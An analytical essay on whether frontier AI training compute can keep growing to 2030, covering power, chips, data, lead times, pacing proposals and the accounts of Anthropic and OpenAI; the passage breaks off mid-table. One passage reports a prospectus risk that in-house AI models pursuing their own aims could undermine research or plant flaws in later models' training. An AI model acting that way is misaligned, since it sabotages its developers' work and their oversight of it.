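That run trained GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Our World in Data. The largest runs known in August 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵, so the record has grown 4.1-fold a year since then. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ by August 2030, it would have to grow 3.9-fold a year.

The recent part of that record shows slower growth. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025, and the largest run on the chart fourteen months later was less than twice that size. Growth may have slowed, or the chart may be missing larger runs. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

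AI's power use has grown faster than Epoch AI assumed in 2024. Its study that year started from 3 gigawatts of AI data centers in North America at the end of 2023, and the study's central path implies about 8 gigawatts by mid-2026. By then, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. If power use were split the same way, even 20 gigawatts worldwide would mean about 14 in the United States.

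The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 35 percent of its maximum speed for 100 days, a site that size could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations, nearly five times GPT-6 Astra's total.

Growth in the largest single site looks set to slow. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months from November 2026, it would reach about 6 million by then. The projected training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million. After Hyperion, a single site could reach that number in mid-2029 if capacity doubled every seven months, or in early 2030 at the slower pace implied by Hyperion. Either date leaves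 little room for delay, although a developer could also link several sites.

A power shortage would take time to fix, even for a developer with enough money. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that paying for its own gas plants would add only about 20 percent to a developer's hardware costs, rising to perhaps 40 percent by 2030 because chips were getting cheaper faster than they were becoming energy-efficient. But new transmission lines typically take about ten years, new power plants had recently waited five years to connect to the US grid, and transformers could take two years to arrive. Companies can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site, since gas and solar plants can be built in under two years.

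### Chip supply

Chips now look like the tighter constraint. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further during that period, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

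This is close to the 2024 study's projection. The study assumed that each year factories would make 30 to 100 percent more AI chips and new chips would be 44 percent faster. Together, these would multiply computing power by 1.9 to 2.9 a year. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the memory itself limited supply more than wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips.

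Individual suppliers can still grow rapidly for short periods. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By comparison, analysts had expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in all of 2024.

Frontier training compute has been growing 5-fold a year, twice as fast as new chip capacity. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of new capacity would double every year. In the table, this share starts at an assumed 3 percent. The table also shows the slower 4-fold growth in training compute from the 2024 study.

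| Years from now | Share if training compute grows 5× a year | Share if it grows 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 6% | 5% |
| 2 | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 24% | 12% |
| 4 | 48% | 20% |
| 5 | 96% | 31% |

A single run can't take 96 percent of the world's new chips, because other companies want them and the developer also needs chips to serve its customers. Epoch AI's central estimate in 2024 was that one run could use at most 26 percent of the world's AI chips. On the 5-fold path, a run would reach that share a little after the third year.

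The starting share of 3 percent is an assumption, and the actual share may well be lower. Each halving of it postpones the limit by a year on the 5-fold path. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter, running for a year at 35 percent of their maximum speed, could perform about 23 times as many operations as GPT-6 Astra's training took, and other companies ship chips too. However, a three-month run needs a larger share of the chips while it lasts than the same training spread over a year.

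Some developers' computing power can temporarily grow faster than the total supply if they outbid others. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold, and each dollar buys more computing power than it did the year before. Both companies are therefore probably taking a rising share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely.

The 2024 study also assumed that a company could use about 80 percent of its chips for training, which now seems high. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When paying customers are waiting, a company gives up more revenue for each chip it uses for training. Newer hardware relieves some of this pressure. Over a recent year, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips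 have better memory and connections as well as faster arithmetic.

### Increases that companies can make only once

Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a few years if developers use their chips differently. Final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Raising that share to half would allow a fivefold increase in the compute for final runs, or one year's growth at the old rate, but would leave less for the experiments that find better methods. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles a chip's speed, which equals about five months of growth at that rate. Longer runs also help, although Epoch AI doubted that developers would let one last more than a year, since better methods would make the model out of date before it was finished.

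Reinforcement learning brought a much larger increase of this kind. Post-training began at about a hundredth of pretraining compute, so at Epoch AI's estimated pace of tenfold every four months, it would catch up in eight months. After that, it could grow only about as fast as the developer's total compute, unless the developer cut pretraining.

When reinforcement learning reaches a large share of total compute, its contribution to progress should slow sharply unless the methods improve, because companies can't cheaply increase its compute a hundredfold again.

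### Lead times

Bigger projects also take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that this would soon slow the growth of compute, and estimated how long each kind of project takes:

| What the developer has to do | Developer's investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
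| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The argument assumes that investors are unsure what more compute will earn. They won't fund a thousandfold expansion at once, so they fund perhaps a tenfold one, wait for the resulting model to reach customers, and then decide whether to continue. As a rough illustration, if a tenfold step takes two years, compute grows about 3.2-fold a year. Growth falls to about 2.2-fold a year if the next step takes three years, and to 1.8-fold if it takes four.

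Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

Companies can start a project before they have the results of the previous one, and some build faster than expected. xAI finished the first Colossus data center in 122 days, when a typical project of that size took one to two years. Epoch AI also conceded that AI might shorten construction, or that better tests might let investors judge a model's value before its release.

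So far the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI now estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about 2.1 years to build, near the low end of the range in the table. In the 2025 article, it expected Meta to finish Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030. The newer forecast of 3.7 million H100 equivalents at Hyperion by January 2028 suggests faster construction, unless that capacity is only the first part of the site. OpenAI's 3-fold growth in compute spending also exceeds the 2.2-fold rate from which Epoch AI expected a slowdown.

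Chips have their own lead times. Nesov, a commentator on AI hardware, expects companies to install most units of an Nvidia system announced for 2027 only in 2029. A developer's plans for the next two or three years therefore depend heavily on orders it has already placed, and if investors suddenly changed their minds, it would take about that long to affect the size of new models.

### Human text, repetition and synthetic data

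The supply of text is the most uncertain constraint. The 2024 study put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, compared with about 15 trillion in the largest known training datasets of the time. To convert text into compute, it used a common rule of thumb in which a developer gets the lowest loss for its compute by training on about 20 tokens per weight. A training run takes about 6 operations for each weight and token, so with D tokens,

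C = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Doubling the text therefore supports a run four times as large, because the model grows along with the dataset.

| Text | Tokens | Matching run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | 56 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Best fifth of the indexed web | 100 trillion | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| Whole indexed web | 500 trillion | 7.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Enough for the run projected for 2030 | 816 trillion | 2 × 10²⁹ |
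| High estimate, including private text | 3,000 trillion | 2.7 × 10³⁰ |

The second row matters most for the next few years. Developers discard much of the text they collect, and the makers of FineWeb, a public collection of web text, discarded about 85 percent of theirs. If only a fifth of the web is good enough, a developer that trains on each page once can use only about three times GPT-6 Astra's compute. Many developers also use far more than 20 tokens per weight. At 100 tokens per weight, a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about 125 trillion tokens, more than the best fifth of the web contains.

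A developer can train on the same text several times, and the high end of Epoch AI's range allows ten passes. Five passes over the best fifth of the web provide as much training text as one pass over all of it, but heavy repetition makes text less useful, as Patel and Han warned.

Images and video could add more training data. Epoch AI counted roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, and guessed that each image or second is worth 22 tokens of text, or about 440 trillion tokens in total. The plausible range is 2 to 290 tokens each, and nobody knows how much a model learns about reasoning from video. Epoch AI thought copyright would remove little of the web but might cut off books and newspapers, which are among the best sources.

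The remaining source of training data is text written by other models. This synthetic data can be better than the model's usual output, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Developers can generate many solutions to a programming problem, run them all, and train on the ones that work. They can also let a weaker model reason at length and train a stronger model on the results.

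Epoch AI estimated how much compute it would take for an older model to write the training text for a new model trained with ten times its compute. Making the older model reason step by step improves its writing about as much as ten times the training compute would, but the writing then takes ten times as much compute to generate. By this estimate, generating the dataset takes about as much compute as training the new model on it, so the total doubles. At 5-fold annual growth in compute, a doubling equals only about five months of progress.

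If that estimate is right, running out of human text would delay larger models by months rather than stop them. But the estimate was speculative, and at the time nobody had shown that the method worked for frontier pretraining. Checking answers is easy in mathematics and programming, but much harder for a legal argument or a business plan. An imperfect checker lets some errors through, and producing more candidates doesn't remove them. Models trained too heavily on the output of other models can also get worse, a problem known as model collapse.

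Developers now use synthetic text widely, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before, so a shortage of text had not stopped progress by then. But OpenAI measured that loss on code, where synthetic data should work best.

### How earlier forecasts of a slowdown turned out

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead. Companies were reportedly getting too little from larger pretraining runs, and the cool reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining was "hitting a wall" and said that companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use instead.

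These reports were partly right, since OpenAI's pretraining loss had stalled. But people who took a stall in one method at one company for a general limit were proved wrong within months. Models improved faster than before by other means, as Caputo's account would suggest, and the pretraining loss began to fall quickly in 2026.

In 2025, along with its correct forecast that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI predicted that the easy growth of reinforcement learning would end within about a year. If that has happened, it hasn't slowed overall progress. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November 2026, a score that Bogaart and colleagues describe as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index, so comparisons with its older forecasts are approximate. Better base models may have made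 up for slower gains from reinforcement learning, or those gains may have lasted longer than expected.

Epoch AI's lead-time forecast has not failed in the same way, because it allowed training runs to keep growing 5-fold for one or two years, until 2027, while developers moved compute from other uses. Whitfill and colleagues projected a slowdown beginning in about 2028, so neither prediction can be tested yet.

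The forecasts that failed all treated a problem with one source of improvement as a limit on every source. The remaining forecasts are based on factories, construction times and budgets. These constraints are harder to escape because they also restrict the experiments researchers need to find a new source of improvement. But the growth of AI's power supply since 2024 shows that estimates of physical limits can also be too cautious.

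Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) includes a scenario in which chip production, the electricity grid or the connections between machines hold back progress. Anthropic considers this unlikely, partly because progress has not slowed on any of the capabilities it measures. That is weak evidence about supply, since a shortage wouldn't affect capability scores until it began to limit development. Anthropic's stronger argument is that AI increasingly does the research itself, which could produce efficiency gains large enough to make up for scarce chips.

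### Limits by choice

Developers might also slow down deliberately. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development together. His first essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and talks with China alongside continued export controls. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that Amodei's call left open how anyone would measure the pace.

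Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, set a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely, and slow progress across the frontier as a whole. Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits.

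Kaplan describes a proposal by Pachocki in which each company would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Capping loss has an advantage over capping compute because it also limits gains from better methods. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, who posts as Tenobrus, making much the same point, that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

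But a company could stay within a loss limit and still make its models much more capable through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models improved this way between GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks a loss limit would need other safeguards alongside it. Mowshowitz adds that companies use different tokenizers and datasets, so one company's loss can't be compared directly with another's. A common limit would need a shared test text and a correction for tokenizers. Otherwise, each company would need its own limit.

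Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. The compute breakdown would also help with projections, because outsiders could see how much more compute a company could move into training.

A harder problem is whether companies will slow down while they compete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster by trying to lead on safety from near the front of the race. Amodei acknowledges the tension but argues that a leading company has more influence over how others behave. Mowshowitz replies that a company could set the same example from second place.

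If the proposals took effect, they could make frontier models arrive later than the supply of chips would allow, but not necessarily make them cheaper to build. A company that has ordered data centers two years ahead has to pay for them even if it is not allowed to use them for a larger training run, though it could use the extra chips to serve customers.

### The rule on remote access to chips

US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best American chips, but not from renting them in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, 2026).

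Chinese developers have few good alternatives at home. About 10 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 105,000 H100s. That is only 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, and roughly what the largest site in the world had in September 2024.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely. The rule restricts who may use the chips, not how many the factories make, so it has little effect on the worldwide supply calculation. Its main effect on the business case would be to slow companies that follow the frontier, giving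 the leading American developers more time to earn money from each model.

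## Company accounts and the business case for the next model

A longer lead over rivals is worth money only if a model earns more during that lead than it cost, and until recently outsiders could only guess both amounts. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus a company must file in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results.

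### Anthropic's accounts in 2026

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Compute, its largest expense, also grew quickly. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

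| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 | −$0.6 billion |

The first row is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still earning less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute at the end of 2025.

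In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described a structural problem with margins: the more customers an AI company wins, the more it spends on serving them. Anthropic's first-half results did not show this pattern, since revenue grew much faster than compute. The third quarter fits the warning better, because Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half the quarter's total, under short-term contracts that cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. A company that orders too little capacity in advance turns customers away or, like Anthropic, pays extra at short notice.

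The operating loss makes the third quarter look worse than it was because it includes a $2.0 billion charge for a program that matches employees' donations. That charge required no cash in the quarter, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's adjusted margin, which excludes the charge and the cost of shares given to employees, fell from 19 to 15 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The adjusted margin is generous, though, because those shares are a real cost to the other owners.

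Anthropic's net losses are much larger, at $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, but they are a poor measure of its business performance. Most of each loss comes from notes that convert into shares. The notes rose in value as Anthropic did, and it had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no cash. In the first half, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors since its founding and still has $131 billion.

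Outsiders know less about how the compute bill is split between research and serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the first half. If that is right, about $6.5 billion of the $8.9 billion, or nearly three quarters, went to research, training and other uses.

### OpenAI's accounts

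The best figures for OpenAI are older and come from its audited accounts for 2025, which became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and which the Financial Times verified. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.1 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion. OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned, and close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research compute that year, which would be roughly a quarter of its total costs.

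Comparing these accounts with Anthropic's 2026 results would be unfair to OpenAI, because both companies have grown so much since. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's revenue had passed an annual rate of $40 billion by August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. It adds a reported $65 billion for Anthropic, for a combined $105 billion.

OpenAI has also promised to buy more compute than Anthropic. In a September 2026 newsletter post, Parekh (2026) put OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion. Anthropic has since signed further commitments.

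### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

By the time of the amendment, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Tully examined seven of the contracts, together worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of that amount, or $441 billion, and has to pay it whether or not it uses the capacity.

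Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with it than it has committed to spend on compute. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which was one fortieth of the compute bills it could not cancel. Kahn reports that the company has been offering lower prices to customers who sign for several years and commit to a minimum.

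Anthropic's prospectus includes a long list of risks, as American law requires. The company wrote of its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," but it also wrote, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time."

Other risk factors concern the models themselves. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models write "a large and growing share" of the company's code and do more and more of its research. If those models pursued aims of their own, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models, so the automation Anthropic relies on for faster progress could also set it back.

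In the first amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In a further amendment on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. Investors are buying into a company that expects progress to speed up, although it also expects its own revenue to grow more slowly.

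### Does each model pay for itself?

Amodei argued in 2025 that a company can lose more money every year even though each of its models makes a profit. In his example, costs grew tenfold with each generation, but the same thing happens with slower growth. Suppose a model costs 1 and earns 2 the following year, when its successor costs 3, and that costs and earnings both triple every year after that. Each model earns twice what it cost, but the company loses 1 in the second year, 3 in the third and 9 in the fourth.

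| Year | Revenue from the last model | Spending on the next model | Result for the year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | −3 | −5 |
| 3, if training continues | 18 | 27 | −9 | −14 |
| 3, if training stops | 18 | 0 | +18 | +13 |

The final total of 13 is the profit on the first three models (1 + 3 + 9). More generally, if each model earns m times its cost and costs grow g-fold a year,

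result for the year = cost of the last model × (m − g)

A model makes a profit when m is above 1, but the company makes an annual profit only when m is above g. In the example, m is 2 and g is 3, so the losses grow as long as the company keeps training.

If rivals instead match each model in half the time, its revenue halves. The models then earn 1, 3 and 9, exactly what they cost. The company loses 1, then 2, then 6. If it stops training after the third model, the last 9 of revenue brings the running total back to zero, and investors have earned nothing for taking a large risk.

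Companies don't publish accounts for individual models, but Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 allow a rough estimate of m. Revenue was $16.3 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion for serving customers and about $8.0 billion for non-compute costs such as staff and sales leaves $5.9 billion to repay earlier investment. Compute spending has grown fourfold a year, so it was probably about $2.2 billion in the first half of 2025 and $4.5 billion in the second. This puts m at about 2.6 if the models on sale came from the earlier spending, or about 1.3 if they came from the later spending.

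Both results are above 1, which supports Amodei's argument. They may be too low, because the calculation counts staff who were already working on new models as a cost of the old ones. But the results depend on Kahn's figure for the cost of serving customers, and on a half-year in which Anthropic's revenue grew extraordinarily fast. One good half-year can't show that the next, much larger investment will pay off equally well.

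OpenAI's headline accounts for 2025 don't show whether its models earn back what they cost to build. Its revenue was about 2.6 times the $5 billion it had spent on research compute in 2024, but part of that revenue went to serving customers and paying staff. The company's operating loss of $20.9 billion could mean that its models don't pay for themselves, or that it is investing in much larger ones.

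### What happens if progress slows down or speeds up

The table below continues the example from the point where the company has just spent 9 on its third model.

| What happens in the next year | Revenue | Spending on the next model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs keep tripling | 18 | 27 | −9 |
| Costs keep tripling, and rivals match the model in half the time | 9 | 27 | −18 |
| The next model costs the same as the last | 18 | 9 | +9 |
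| The same, but rivals match the model in half the time | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| The same, and competition also halves the price | 4.5 | 9 | −4.5 |
| Training stops | 18 | 0 | +18 |

In a slowdown, a company keeps what it saves on training only if rivals slow down as well or customers have some other reason to stay. If nothing else changed, spending less on the next model would turn a loss of 9 into a profit of 9. But when the best model stops improving, followers soon catch up, and customers can then choose between nearly identical models by price.

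Stopping altogether is profitable for a year at most, because in the following year the company has nothing new to sell. Spending commitments could eliminate even that profit. If the company had signed contracts for the 27 it planned to spend and could not cancel 70 percent of them, it would owe 18.9 and earn 18. It could use some of the spare chips to serve more customers, but a company whose model is falling behind is unlikely to attract them.

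Faster progress has the opposite effect. Suppose each generation still costs three times as much as the last but replaces it after six months instead of a year. Unless customers pay twice as much per month, each model only earns back its cost, and the losses of 2 and 6 come within one year instead of two. Old models keep some customers at lower prices after a successor arrives, so the real effect would be somewhat milder.

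Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, fast enough to make up for a much shorter life for each model. Growth fell to 47 percent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks this happened because Anthropic's models had become less attractive relative to the competition. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, some customers had trouble with Fable's data retention rules, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. But Astra came out only in September, so it can't explain much of the slowdown in a quarter that began in July. Some people also claim that customers use less AI in summer. If Mowshowitz is right, though, a few months of relative weakness were enough to slow Anthropic's revenue growth, even while the industry advanced quickly.

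Price cuts and contractual discounts had a smaller effect, reducing Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, or 3 percent of what it would otherwise have been. By contrast, the price of a fixed level of performance on Roodman's benchmarks has been falling by 47 percent a quarter. Anthropic can avoid most of that fall because its customers keep moving to newer models, but it has to keep spending heavily to develop them.

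### The commodity trap

The worst rows of the table, in which rivals catch up and prices fall, resemble what Narayanan and Kapur call the commodity trap in *Up the Stack*. In economists' simple model of this, named after Joseph Bertrand, two firms sell the same product and each can take the other's customers by charging slightly less. They keep undercutting each other until the price only just covers the cost of making one more unit. For an AI company, that price would cover the cost of running its AI model for one more answer but leave nothing to repay the cost of training.

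Real markets usually avoid this result because products differ or buyers find it hard to switch. Narayanan and Kapur argue that AI models come unusually close to the textbook case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models of similar quality at similar cost, anyone can compare them on public benchmarks, and software tools let a business send each request to whichever model is cheapest. AI companies also lack the local monopolies that let railways charge more in towns no other line served. Cheaper models just behind the frontier would make it hard for the leaders to keep prices high by agreement.

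They also looked at six older industries with expensive infrastructure. In the late 1990s, telecom companies increased their network capacity 186,000-fold in seven years, after which prices crashed and investors lost about $2 trillion. Airlines typically keep 2 to 4 percent of their revenue as profit, often too little to repay their investors. Most of the gains went to customers and to businesses built on the infrastructure. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the poor returns of railways, electricity and telecoms. If he is right, the history is weaker evidence about AI, which governments regulate much more lightly.

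One of their calculations seems too pessimistic. They find that if the world invests $4 trillion to $8 trillion in AI infrastructure and has to recover it in five years from a net margin of 5 percent, the industry needs annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion. But a net margin is what remains after all costs, including the yearly loss in value of data centers and chips, so the calculation counts the investment twice. Spread over five years, the investment comes to $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year, and revenue has to cover that plus running costs. The yearly investment alone is still roughly 8 to 15 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning in August 2026, although other companies will also use the infrastructure.

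Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to make the business viable by selling products and services built around their models. Makers of business software have taken a similar approach for decades, with gross margins of 75 percent or more. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue. In early 2026, Anthropic still earned most of its revenue by selling direct access to its models, but its programming tool, Claude Code, was growing very fast. The furthest step in this direction would be a "digital worker" that joins a company's teams and learns how they operate. Replacing it would mean losing that knowledge, so the company might keep paying for it even if a rival's model were better. AI developers would face strong competition here from firms such as Microsoft, which already sell software to most large businesses.

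The accounts contain some support for this reply. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning its customers of a year ago now spend nine times as much in total. More than 11,900 customers have each spent at least $100,000 in the past year. But growing use doesn't prove that customers are unable to leave. A business might spend nine times as much on Claude this year because it is the best model for the job, and move next year if another model is better.

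Chinese developers charge low prices for models some months behind the frontier, yet the six leading Chinese companies earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. If models were already a commodity, those low prices should have won them more of the market. Distrust of Chinese suppliers, or their shortage of chips for serving customers, may explain part of the gap.

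Timing explains much of the disagreement. The theory assumes identical products, but models are not identical while each new release is clearly better than the last. Narayanan and Kapur call the current situation an "upgrade treadmill" and expect the trap to close when the upgrades slow, so good results from 2026 are weak evidence against their view. They also consider it highly implausible that one company will escape competition through AI that rapidly improves itself, whereas Anthropic has made recursive self-improvement the core of its plan. If they are right, Anthropic would need its products to keep customers once its models no longer stand out.

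### The case for ever-larger models

Some critics doubt the business case even while progress continues. Many tasks don't need the best model, and Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest and most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

The obvious reply is that revenue is growing quickly. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye note that technology companies earning more than $1 billion very rarely even double their revenue in a year. They combine the two companies' revenue because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, and customers who switch between the two add nothing to the total.

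This is strong evidence that customers want what the two companies sell, but it can't show how much they would have paid for good products built on smaller models. The latest figures are also less impressive. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Its actual third-quarter revenue works out to $68 billion a year, so if both figures use the same definition, revenue can hardly have grown in August and September. Mowshowitz expects growth to have picked up again in the fourth quarter.

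### Will financing limit compute?

Even a company with profitable models has to pay for its next model before that model earns any revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026), which used Anthropic as a test case, noted that the largest developers were planning projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits and perhaps more than they could raise themselves. It still concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

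Later events support that conclusion. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company offered 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Investors were soon willing to pay more. On 27 November, chief financial officer Krishna Rao (2026) reported in *SEC Form 4* selling shares at $90 to $92.

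The word "immediate" is an important qualifier, however. The next table applies assumed growth rates to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter results. Only the first of these rates, 4-fold growth in compute spending, matches the recent trend.

| Billions of dollars a year | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spending, growing 4-fold | 40 | 160 | 640 |
| Compute spending, growing 2.5-fold | 40 | 100 | 250 |
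| Revenue, tripling | 68 | 204 | 612 |
| Revenue, doubling | 68 | 136 | 272 |

If revenue only doubles each year while compute spending quadruples, Anthropic would be $24 billion short after one year, which it could easily pay from its reserves. After two years the gap would be $368 billion a year before staff costs, more than its reserves and the share sale could cover together. If compute spending instead grows 2.5-fold a year, revenue would cover it in both years even if revenue only doubles annually. Factories may not be able to supply enough chips for 4-fold growth anyway, which could keep Anthropic from running short of money.

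Anthropic has also left much of the financing to its suppliers. A data center that uses one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, by Epoch AI's estimate, so Anthropic's reserves would pay for fewer than four. When Anthropic rents capacity from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the supplier pays these costs upfront and recovers them over the life of the contract. Anthropic has begun to buy chips itself for some sites, which will require more of its own money upfront.

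The suppliers' funds are limited too. In June, Epoch AI found that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to reach a point, by the third quarter of 2026, where their combined spending on data centers and other long-term assets exceeds what their operations bring in. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace, and lenders would want to know whether customers like Anthropic can pay.

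## Economic studies of many companies training similar models

Lenders and shareholders are funding several companies to build models of similar quality at about the same time. How much of that money is wasted depends on how much the companies duplicate one another's work.

### Which companies are at the frontier

The number of frontier developers depends on whether one measures computing power or model performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, the five best-equipped American developers use. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

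| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Arena rating, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1,481 |
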